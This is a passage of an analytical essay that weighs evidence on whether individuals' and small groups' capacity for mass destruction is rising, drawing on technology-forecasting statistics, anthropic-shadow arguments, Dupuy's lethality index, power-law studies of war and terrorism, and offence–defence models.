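The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic result. With a million holders and a yearly chance of 1 in a billion for each, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ (a million billion billion) would still be communicating after 56,000 years. Sotos suggests this could explain why we see no others. But the calculation gives every civilisation the same E and P. If one in a million found a lasting defence, about one in a million would survive.

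In the model, the holders act independently and the first use always ends civilisation, so nobody learns from failed attempts. On Earth, a failed attempt would probably lead governments to restrict access to the technology, which would lower E, P or both.

### How many people would want to

A common reply is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction. A reader on Econlib noted in 2015 that no attack like that of 11 September 2001 had happened since, although he thought one would be fairly cheap to organise. If so, good police work or a lack of willing attackers has kept people safe more than a lack of means has.

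Bostrom replies that the apocalyptic residual could plausibly include more than one person in a million, and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. He adds that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction and would probably have used them.

The 8,000 are a danger only if they also have the means. If 180,000 people had the means and one in a million of them was willing, the chance that even one person had both would be about 16 per cent. If everyone had the means, thousands of people would almost certainly have both. The rarity of willing attackers is therefore a good answer only while few people have the means. The calculation also assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to be willing. Years of training and checks by employers may weed out some dangerous people, but Sotos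 points out that someone might acquire the skills precisely to end civilisation.

Schneier warned in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that a single attacker or small group can now cause more destruction than ever before. The general decline in violence described by the psychologist Steven Pinker is some comfort, but average violence can fall while the harm that the most violent person could do keeps rising. Large terrorist attacks have been much rarer than small ones, but that record reflects the weapons attackers had at the time.

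### Skill, helpers and tacit knowledge

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued on his blog, The Technium, that "no solo genius can destroy mankind", because that kind of power takes cooperation. He mocked the film villain who runs a hideout full of advanced machines he invented himself, and wrote that in real life one person has trouble keeping three computers and a network going. He also proposed as a theorem that an individual working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

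The theorem seems too strong. In Dupuy's index, a soldier with a 1903 rifle scores 39 times as high as one with a sword, and in 2011 a single attacker killed 77 people in Norway. Kelly's point about cooperation is much better and doesn't depend on the theorem. A weapon that could kill 77 people is still very far from one that could threaten civilisation.

Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing something and cannot fully write down. Written instructions rarely explain how to notice that a step has gone slightly wrong, or what to do about it. Someone who has the instructions but not the experience may fail repeatedly without knowing why. This is a strong objection to counting everyone who could read a recipe as able to follow it, and it also applies to Sotos's use of author counts.

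Attackers can make up for missing skills by recruiting helpers, but each helper might expose the plot. Suppose every member has a 5 per cent chance per year of exposing it, through carelessness or a change of heart. A plot by two people then has about a 10 per cent chance of exposure within a year. The chance rises to 64 per cent with 20 people and over 99 per cent with 100. The same arithmetic makes an attack likely when many people have the means to carry one out.

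Those who worry about small groups reply that a recipe for ruin would by definition need no rare skill, and that technology often removes the need for skill. Early photographers had to prepare their own chemicals, but anyone can now take a good picture with a phone because engineers have built the know-how into it. The same could happen to dangerous skills, and AI systems might supply some of the know-how as advice.

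Nielsen does not claim that many people could cause a catastrophe today, and tacit knowledge is a good reason to doubt that they could. It is a weaker reason to think they never will be able to, because the amount of skill a task requires can fall. Neither Kelly nor Nielsen measures how fast it is falling for dangerous tasks.

### The missing data

Hanson made the most direct objection to the claimed trend. He wrote that people in the technology world kept warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, computers and other means, but he was sceptical because nobody had shown him data in which any of these harms followed such a trend. He quoted a post by Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks and had looked for a trend himself. Sandberg plotted Dupuy's index and saw superexponential growth up to the hydrogen bomb. But when he divided each score by the weapon's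 price, a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon came out about equal. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

Kott and colleagues published a partial series for guns in 2019, after Hanson's post, but their small-arms composite leaves out price and may not measure harm. The Incidental Economist's *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* points to an increase in the frequency and overall lethality of mass shootings in the United States. Those figures record harm done, so they depend on how many people chose to attack as well as on what their weapons could do. Neither series approaches the scale of a threat to civilisation.

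Nielsen argues that better evidence is hard to provide. The most convincing proof that a recipe for ruin exists would be the recipe itself, and anyone who found one would be wise not to publish it. But if the recipe stays secret, outsiders cannot tell a well-founded warning from a mistaken one.

The lack of data weakens Karpathy's claim more than Bostrom's. Karpathy asserted a steady rise, which should have left some trace in the record. Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one sufficiently bad invention, which could arrive without any earlier trend, much as nuclear fission did. This avoids Hanson's objection, but it also means that past data cannot support Bostrom's hypothesis.

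The remaining argument is that one success may be enough. Lack of skill, fear of betrayal and the rarity of willing attackers all lower the odds, but not to zero, and even small odds add up over many attempts. The force of this argument depends on how much damage a single success could do. It would take hundreds of attacks that each destroyed one city to devastate civilisation, and governments could respond after the first, but a single attack that killed billions would leave them no such chance.

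## How far a forecast can be carried from a few data points

People who expect destructive capability to keep growing and people who doubt it mostly rely on the same short record, and they disagree first about how far anyone can extrapolate from it. Extrapolation has worked better than its critics sometimes admit, but researchers have tested it mainly on the costs of civilian technologies, where the data are much better than for weapons.

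### Trend rules that worked

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for predicting what a technology will cost. They collected yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested the rules by hindcasting: for each past year, they fitted the rules to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with the actual costs that followed.

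The two best rules were simple. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law predicted slightly better than Moore's law. The two were close because production usually grew exponentially, which makes their forecasts nearly the same. A more elaborate rule that combined them fitted the past well but predicted badly, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

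Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew the further ahead they forecast, at a rate they could estimate. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times for 2030.

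Later tests have mostly supported the simple rules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law made only slightly better forecasts than Moore's law. The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Moore's law, fitted to transistor counts up to 2014, gave ranges that contained all the counts up to 2018. In another test, a model of competing technologies fitted to data from 1970 to 2000 predicted the figures for 2016 better than Moore's law did.

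Extrapolation has also done better than asking experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for energy technologies against actual 2019 costs. The extrapolated ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally narrower. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. The forecasts also covered at most ten years, according to CORDIS's summary of the study, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*.

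### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast forecast errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks offset one another only by chance, so their effects accumulate.

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes, takes their average as the drift, and projects it τ years ahead. If K is the typical size (standard deviation) of a shock, the forecast goes wrong in two ways:

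- Each future year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τK².
- The estimated drift is itself uncertain, with variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the two parts add up:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A ten-year forecast based on five past changes has an error variance of 10 + 100/5 = 30 units, and one based on fifty has a variance of 10 + 100/50 = 12. The typical error is the square root of the variance, or about 5.5 times the size of a yearly shock with five changes and 3.5 times with fifty. The table gives the variance at other horizons.

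| Steps ahead (τ) | 5 past changes | 50 past changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 28 | 20 |
| 50 | 550 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 2,100 | 300 | 100 |

When a forecast extends as far ahead as the record extends back, half of its error comes from not knowing the growth rate. Beyond that, most of it does. Six record-setting weapons provide only five changes from which to estimate the rate, so uncertainty about the rate is the main source of error in a forecast more than five steps ahead.

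These figures are too low, because the forecaster must also estimate K from the same data. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises it from 30 to 60 for five changes but only from 12 to about 12.5 for fifty. With three changes or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only five past changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Meng and colleagues found the opposite, so neither error is a safe basis for correcting a new forecast.

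The result is impressive, but it applies to technologies that people already knew were improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks. If weapons behave similarly, the steepest trends are the hardest to forecast.

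### Why weapons are harder

Nagy and colleagues accepted a series only if it kept the same functional unit throughout and covered at least ten years without a gap. None of the weapons series in this debate meets both conditions.

Most of them also consist of records, so a few exceptional weapons represent whole eras. A record can only rise or stay level. If a hundred attempts vary at random and nobody gets any better, on average about five will still set a new record, and a thousand attempts will produce about seven or eight. Rising records therefore do not by themselves show that typical weapons improved. In electronics, typical products are much worse than the best. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analysed 1.74 million product records and found that, for the median capability they studied in detail, only about 1.5 per cent of products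 were at least three-quarters as good as the best.

Records also arrive unevenly. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied more than 6.8 million attempts in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1. Records came faster than luck alone would produce, but in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. Early differences between tasks grew instead of averaging out, which made progress fairly predictable in the short run and unpredictable in the long run. This may be relevant to explosive yield, where the record has stood since 1961, but the comparison is loose because Yin and Wang counted attempts, whereas governments stopped trying to build larger bombs.

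Analysts of weapons usually choose their measure after seeing the history. If someone tries ten unrelated measures, each with a one in ten chance of looking like a smooth trend by accident, the chance that at least one will do so is 65 per cent. Real measures of weapons overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but readers rarely learn how many measures an analyst tried. The choice of measure can also make a jump in the trend appear or disappear, as the dispute over the atomic bomb showed.

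Even with an agreed measure, several curves may fit the same points, as the five growth models for small arms did. Forecasters of civilian technology have the same problem. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, different defensible models gave materially different cost projections even with the same assumed rate of learning.

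A single jump can also supply most of the growth. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 78 per cent of substantial advances in electronic components lasted only one year, and that the first year's gain averaged 79 per cent of the three-year improvement. Part of that concentration comes from their method, since each three-year window had to begin with an advance. Their forecasting test is stronger evidence, as adding 20 indicators of products and competition to models of 204 capabilities did not improve forecasts of the next advance.

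The random-walk method handles jumps especially badly because its average yearly change depends only on the first and last data points. The strength of explosives per kilogram doubled about every 600 years up to 1942. Including the Nagasaki bomb shortens the average doubling time to about 87 years, yet over the next fifteen years the best weapons doubled in strength about every 18 months. A forecaster could not have predicted that rate from either average. The error formula would also have understated the possible error, since it estimates the size of future shocks from past ones. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in the costs they studied, but the history of explosives contains at least one.

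Finally, analysts often continue a series from one kind of device into another. Kott and colleagues recommend this when the devices serve the same function, because a longer history prevents one period's favourite design from dominating the forecast. This is reasonable for describing the past, but a forecaster also needs to know when the next switch will come and how large a change it will bring, and data on the old device may not show either. The risk of error is greater when the new device does harm in a different way. For example, a trend in the blast area of bombs cannot be extended to biological weapons without a new measure and a new test.

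### How military forecasters have done

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed forecasts made in the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. They extracted 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 judgements, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by favouring the prevailing view, the most knowledgeable experts and clear published evidence.

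A forecast counted as entirely true if, somewhere in the developed world, the system had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit. The results depend on how one adds up the scores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, counting partial credit | 0.76 |
| Forecasts at least half right | 66 of 81 (81%) |
| Forecasts that pointed to a promising and active area of research | 72 of 81 (89%) |

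Kott and colleagues later put the accuracy of such forecasts at about 70–80 per cent, which fairly reflects the first two measures. The 89 per cent figure overstates how well the forecasts predicted dates, because a weapon can remain a promising area of research for decades without anyone finishing it.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technologies averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons for use against targets in direct view averaged only 0.50. Kott and Perconti cite a similar pattern in R. E. Albright's review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright suggested that steady trends in computing were already visible in 1967.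 If so, long forecasts work best where a smooth trend exists, but it is disputed whether one exists for weapons.

A study by S. R. Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti also cite, found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts were correct at horizons of 11 years or more. Much of the gap between this result and Kott and Perconti's may come from the scoring. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, or seven and a half years for a 25-year forecast. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, so a system that arrived fifteen years early still counted as a success. The stricter rule is more relevant to predicting when a threshold will be reached.

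Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and asked whether a system existed, not how much damage it could do. They also did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, an omission they call a profound limitation. A list of forecasts made in 1930 for 1950 could have scored 0.76 without mentioning the atomic bomb.

Kott and colleagues have since made their own numerical forecast. Their curve for small arms implies that by 2050 the composite score will be about six times that of the best weapon in their data. As a check, they added up the gains that current development work might bring and got almost the same total. The agreement is weaker than it looks. The best existing weapon lies below the curve, and nearly half of the predicted rise is needed just to reach it. In the check, most of the gain comes from an assumed 70 per cent increase in effective range,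 which they picked from a plausible span of 50 to 100 per cent.

### What survival so far can show

Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years without destroying itself. One difficulty with treating this as evidence that the danger is small is an observation selection effect. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that any observer will necessarily find that their own species has survived so far.

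Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the effect with a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of a hundred such Earths, fifty would have no eruption, and humanity would survive an eruption on five more. Only five of the 55 Earths with survivors, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past, so an estimate based on their history would be too low by a factor of 5.5. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

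Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this is only half of the calculation. Among worlds that have survived for a long time, the true rate of disasters does tend to be higher than the recorded rate. But a world with a low true rate is more likely to survive that long, so survival is itself evidence of safety. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, which makes the observed rate a reasonable guide. He compares two studies of diet and heart disease. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 learns little from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, but one who picks ten young people at random and sees them all reach 100 learns a great deal.

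Thomas's argument seems stronger, provided that people may treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. The selection effect also matters less for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction, because a collapse would probably leave survivors who remembered it. If humanity's chance of surviving the eruption were 90 per cent, not 10, an estimate based on the record would understate the danger by only about 6 per cent.

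Even on Thomas's view, eighty years of survival is weak evidence because the period is short. If the yearly chance of catastrophe had been a constant 5 per cent, humanity would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving, so a constant risk that high is unlikely. But the chance of surviving would have been about 45 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so survival is only about two-to-one evidence for the 0.1 per cent risk over the 1 per cent risk. It is also evidence about the weapons and governments of those eighty years, and may be a poor guide to the risk from a weapon that nobody has built yet.

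### Early as well as late

Defenders of extrapolation reasonably reply that wide error bars extend in both directions, so a threshold might arrive much sooner than the central forecast as well as much later. Poor data are therefore a reason to prepare sooner if an early crossing would be a disaster and a late one would only allow more time.

Suppose a capability has doubled once a decade on average, with shocks typically as large as one doubling, and the threshold is ten doublings away. The random-walk formula's central forecast is that the capability will cross the threshold in 100 years.

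| Past changes in the record | Chance of being above the threshold after 50 years | Chance of still being below it after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 16% |
| 50 | 2% | 3% |

A shorter record more than triples the chance of an early crossing, but it raises the chance of a very late one even more. The reply therefore holds when the measure has stayed the same, the data give some idea of the growth rate and the size of the shocks, and the harm from an early crossing would far outweigh the benefit of a late one. A government could reasonably act on a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

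An estimated chance of an early crossing merely reflects ignorance when the error bars are wide because nobody knows what to measure, which curve to use or whether the threshold is physically reachable. Farmer and Lafond, for example, estimate the chance that solar panels will become cheaper than a rival technology that starts at a third of their cost. Their central forecast is that this happens after about 11 years. If the rival's cost is more erratic, the chance that solar is cheaper rises for earlier dates and falls for later ones, moving towards 50 per cent in both cases. With unlimited uncertainty, their formula would give 50 per cent at every date, for any two technologies. Someone who gets such a figure for a weapon reaching a catastrophic threshold has learned nothing about the weapon or the catastrophe. They need evidence from outside the trend, such as the physics of the weapon,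 to show that an early crossing is a real possibility.

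## Whether defence and dispersal keep pace with weapons

Even a correct forecast of destructive capability would not show how much harm people will suffer, because people respond to new weapons. Soldiers have mainly responded by spreading out. Trevor Dupuy, who devised the lethality index, found that armies came to lose a smaller share of their men in a day's fighting. Whole wars did not clearly become larger or smaller between 1823 and 2003. Both findings are strong evidence against inferring a trend in deaths from a trend in weapons, but they are weaker evidence about weapons that would leave people no time or room to adapt.

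### Emptier battlefields

The Dupuy Institute's *Revolution in Military Affairs* traces the finding to the same 1964 study as the index. Dupuy later charted it in his book *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare*. A reader commenting on Lawrence's *Dispersion versus Lethality*, a post for the same institute, read the chart as showing that in the Thirty Years War (1618–48) the losing side lost about 30 per cent a day and the winners 20 per cent. The reader put the figures for the Yom Kippur War (1973) at roughly 3 and 2 per cent.

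The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Final Report on Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) attributes the fall to dispersion, the spreading of soldiers over more ground. Its historians compared typical forces of 100,000 men in four wars. For each force, they added up the lethality scores of all its weapons and compared the total with the area it occupied.

| | Napoleonic Wars | American Civil War | First World War | Second World War |
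|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of 100,000 men (square miles) | 8 | 10 | 140 | 1,727 |
| Area per soldier (square metres) | 210 | 270 | 3,600 | 45,000 |
| Combined lethality index (millions) | 5.5 | 14.3 | 232.8 | 1,280.5 |
| Square miles per million points of lethality | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Hours for reserves to cross the area | 3 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 3.9 |

From the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War, the combined lethality of such a force rose 233-fold and the area it occupied rose 215-fold, so dispersion almost kept pace with the weapons. The historians concluded from the table that a force should occupy at least one square mile for every million points of its lethality index, and that its reserves should be able to reach any part of that area within about four hours.

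Armies in the Civil War and the First World War broke the first rule. The historians say that in both periods armies had new weapons but had not yet learned how to fight with them. Civil War infantry still fought in lines, although rifles could hit them from much further away than muskets could. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, British soldiers advanced upright in even lines, and one division lost 218 of its 300 officers and 5,274 of its 8,500 men within two hours. First World War armies also broke the second rule, because their reserves moved on foot and needed more than eight hours to cross the area. The historians think this explains both why attackers struggled to break through and why defenders could not stop a breakthrough until it ran out of supplies. In 1918 the German army replaced the line with small teams that combined machine guns, mortars and movement. By the next war,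 trucks had again brought reserves within four hours' reach.

This is a plausible account of those four wars, but the rules have a weak basis. The historians decided in advance which two wars set the standard and which two were exceptions. They also counted a drop in an army's own casualties as one sign that it had mastered a weapon, so mastery cannot independently explain why casualties fell. They took the areas for the two world wars from a magazine article by an army officer, and they called their own calculations "relatively crude and tentative".

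### How far casualties really fell

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization study gives older figures for the average share of each army killed or wounded in a battle, and these complicate the account.

| Period | Winning side | Losing side |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 10% | 40% |
| Thirty Years War, 1618–48 | 15% | 30% |
| Wars of Louis XIV, 1648–1715 | 11% | 23% |
| Wars of Frederick the Great, 1740–79 | 11% | 17% |
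| French Revolutionary Wars, 1789–1804 | 9% | 16% |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1805–15 | 15% | 20% |

The losers' casualties more than halved before 1800, while the winners' hardly changed. Infantry weapons had improved only modestly by then, so dispersion in response to deadlier weapons can't explain much of the fall. Armies were growing, and large armies tend to lose a smaller share of their men. In hard-fought battles between 1630 and 1811, forces of 8,000 to 9,000 lost about 18 per cent and forces of more than 130,000 lost about 10 per cent. Beaten soldiers in earlier centuries may also have found it harder to escape hand-to-hand fighting.

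The worst days of fighting did not become much safer. American units in the thick of the fighting lost about 20.5 per cent of their men a day in the Meuse-Argonne offensive of October 1918, and about 18 per cent a day at the height of the Normandy campaign in 1944. Those units lost as large a share of their men in a day as armies lost in a whole Napoleonic battle. The decline was in the average daily loss rate across all the soldiers in a large force and all the days of a long battle. Davies (2012), in *Reader response*, makes a similar point about duration. The American force on Iwo Jima took 36 days to win and lost over 30 per cent of its men, while the Japanese lost nearly all of theirs.

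Still, the gap between theoretical and actual lethality was already wide in the Civil War and had grown by 1944. The historians estimate that a Napoleonic cannon caused about 23 casualties a day and a Second World War howitzer about 20, although the howitzer scores 160 times as high on the index.

American medical records provide a check that does not depend on Dupuy's index. Enemy action killed 9.9 of every 1,000 US soldiers a year in the Mexican War of the 1840s, 21.3 in the Union army during the Civil War, 12 in the First World War and 9 in the Second. The rate peaked in the Civil War, as the theory of lagging tactics predicts, and was slightly lower in the Second World War than in the Mexican War, when soldiers fought with smoothbore muskets. But 20th-century armies had far more drivers, clerks and mechanics, who were seldom in range of the enemy. The rates are therefore better evidence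 that casualties did not rise with lethality than they are for any particular estimate of how much dispersion helped.

Lawrence used Dupuy's finding to answer a wider study in which Alexander Kott extended the approach of his small-arms paper. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Data Used for the ARL Paper* (2019), that study covered 195 ground weapons and no aircraft. Lawrence did not dispute that firepower had risen, but he objected that a forecast of firepower alone is incomplete, since soldiers had also fought from further away and made better use of cover. In his view, these changes outweighed the gains in lethality. This is a good argument against reading the curve as a forecast of casualties, though Kott and colleagues had not claimed it was one. It doesn't affect the claim that the weapons themselves improved.

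Dupuy thought that soldiers dispersed mainly out of fear. The Dupuy Institute's *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* points out that swarms of cheap robots would feel no fear, so armies might mass their forces again. If Dupuy was right, the link between lethality and dispersion depends on how human soldiers behave, and it could end when they no longer do most of the fighting.

### The sizes of wars

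Lower daily losses could still add up to deadlier wars, if the wars lasted longer or drew in more people. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and pacifist who had worked with an ambulance unit in the First World War, looked for patterns in the wars of 1820 to 1945. He concluded that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. The probability that a war kills x people is proportional to

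x⁻ᵅ

for wars above some minimum size. The smaller the exponent α, the more common very large wars are.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the largest, the Second World War, caused 16.6 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between outbreaks were consistent with a constant rate. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, sizes fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.53. At that exponent, about 30 per cent of the wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size.

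A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average. The average size of past wars therefore never settles on a stable value, because a single huge war can outweigh all the others. Long stretches with only small wars are normal even if the causes of war have not changed.

This matters for the "long peace" since 1945, which many scholars take as a sign that war is declining. Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths, meaning at least 26,625.

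| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the first period) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To test whether the last row was unusual, he kept the dates of the 95 wars and repeatedly gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical record. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, and about 11 per cent contained a burst of violence like that of 1914–39. The recent pattern would have to last roughly another century to count as statistically significant evidence of change. Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter.

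Weapons became far more destructive over the same 180 years, with Dupuy's index rising by a factor of about 170,000 from the field cannon used in the 1820s to the one-megaton bomb. If the harm done in wars had risen roughly in proportion, Clauset's test would almost certainly have detected it. He calls the stability of war sizes through such changes "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation".

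However, 95 wars are too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The data also cover only battle deaths, so they leave out most of the civilians who died in bombed cities, massacres and famines. The Second World War killed around 65 million people, about four times its battle deaths. Because people in a city can't spread out the way soldiers on a battlefield can, counting only battle deaths is likely to make adaptation look more successful than it was.

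Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by population. The world's population has grown so much since 1823 that wars of constant size kill a falling share of it. Those who see a decline in violence usually prefer the share killed, since it comes closer to one person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that this measure assumes every additional person anywhere adds equally to every war, as if population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He is right if the aim is to learn whether the causes of war have changed. But the share killed is more useful for judging a danger to civilisation, because a death toll that would have killed everyone alive in 1823 would leave most of today's population alive.

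### Beyond the largest war on record

If the power law holds for wars larger than any so far, it gives a probability for a war of any size. Clauset put the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 43 per cent over a hundred years. That estimate projects forward in time, but to a size of war that has already occurred. Estimating the chance of a war that kills 8 billion people would also mean extending the curve to almost 500 times the battle deaths of the Second World War.

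The chance of such a war is about 1.7 per cent per century, using Clauset's exponent of 1.53 and his rate of outbreaks. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar figure in his book *Only the Dead*, about 3 in 10,000 for any one war. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Clauset's standard error is 0.07, and the chance falls to 0.7 per cent if the exponent is raised by that much, to 1.60, and rises to 4.5 per cent if it is lowered to 1.46.

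Even that range assumes that the curve keeps the same shape, which the data neither confirm nor rule out. Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman found in 2009 that other long-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, fitted war sizes about as well as a power law. A lognormal curve can nearly match a power law over the observed sizes and then drop much faster beyond them. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the very largest wars are already rarer than a single power law implies. They suggested that public opposition grows as more of the population is drawn in, and that a war with enough fronts and allies becomes too complicated to run.

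Their explanation suits wars that governments must sustain with soldiers and supplies for years. It is less convincing for a nuclear exchange, which could be over before any public opposition had formed. A better theory of how wars grow would help settle the question, but researchers don't have one. One difficulty is that a war's duration accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in its severity, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025).

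Lemarchand draws the boldest conclusion from the tail, claiming that an event killing everyone is possible within the next few centuries. He combined wars of the last 500 years with terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2006 and found that they followed a single pattern, from attacks that killed a few people to wars that killed tens of millions. He explains the pattern by self-organised criticality, the behaviour of systems such as a growing sandpile, where adding a grain usually does little but sometimes sets off an avalanche, which can be of any size.

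A war that large is possible, but at Clauset's exponent the chance of one is about 5 per cent over three centuries. A sandpile model also cannot show that the means to kill everyone exist, just as it cannot produce an avalanche larger than the pile. Lemarchand has to establish that separately, using his lethality coefficient and studies of nuclear winter.

Lemarchand also reports that the slope of the distribution correlates strongly with the lethality of the weapons in use. If so, more lethal weapons have changed the odds of large events, and a single fixed curve is the wrong model. Clauset found no sign of such a change in wars since 1823. The two results are hard to compare because Lemarchand measured the share of participants killed in battles, whereas Clauset counted deaths in whole wars.

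### Terrorist attacks

In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (2005), Clauset and the computer scientist Maxwell Young studied terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2004. Deaths and injuries again followed a power law, with an exponent close to 2. The pattern held for each type of weapon and changed very little over the 37 years.

Attacks with bombs and guns show similar patterns of severity, which suggests that something other than the weapon, perhaps the size and skill of the groups or the targets within their reach, has a large influence on how rare severe attacks are. If the weapon mainly determined how severe attacks could get, we would expect the two patterns to be quite different. But the finding covers only weapons that terrorists had used often enough to analyse, and none of those could kill millions.

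The difference between the exponents for wars and terrorism also counts against Lemarchand's single curve. With an exponent of 2, a tenfold increase in size cuts the number of events to a tenth, compared with 30 per cent for wars. Over the seven powers of ten he covers, this difference changes the estimated frequency of the largest events by a factor of about 2,000.

### Offence and defence as both sides invest more

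Historical records cannot show how future defences will perform, so some researchers have tried to work it out from the structure of a conflict. The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it by how much each side must invest to win. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more in some kinds of conflict, the extra investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

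In one of their cases, a land invasion, a defender with few soldiers cannot cover a long border, so even a small attacking force can find a gap. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

Their other main case is software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender have the same independent chance of finding each one. The defender fixes every flaw they find, and the attacker gets in by finding any flaw the defender missed.

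| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When neither side searches hard for flaws, the attacker rarely finds any. When both search moderately, the attacker almost always finds one the defender overlooked. When both search very thoroughly, the defender repairs nearly all of them. This simplified example follows the same pattern as Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, in which more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender, and it shows why a period of growing danger need not continue.

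This optimistic conclusion depends on defenders making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that an attacker who invests will clearly gain if the defender does not, and that many organisations spend little on security. The conclusion also depends on the number of software flaws being limited, but programmers keep adding new ones.

Not every conflict follows this course. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military scenarios, and missiles probably favour the attacker. If a defence stops 90 per cent of missiles, one gets through when ten are fired and a hundred get through when a thousand are fired. The defending country is far worse off in the second case, even though its defence is equally efficient.

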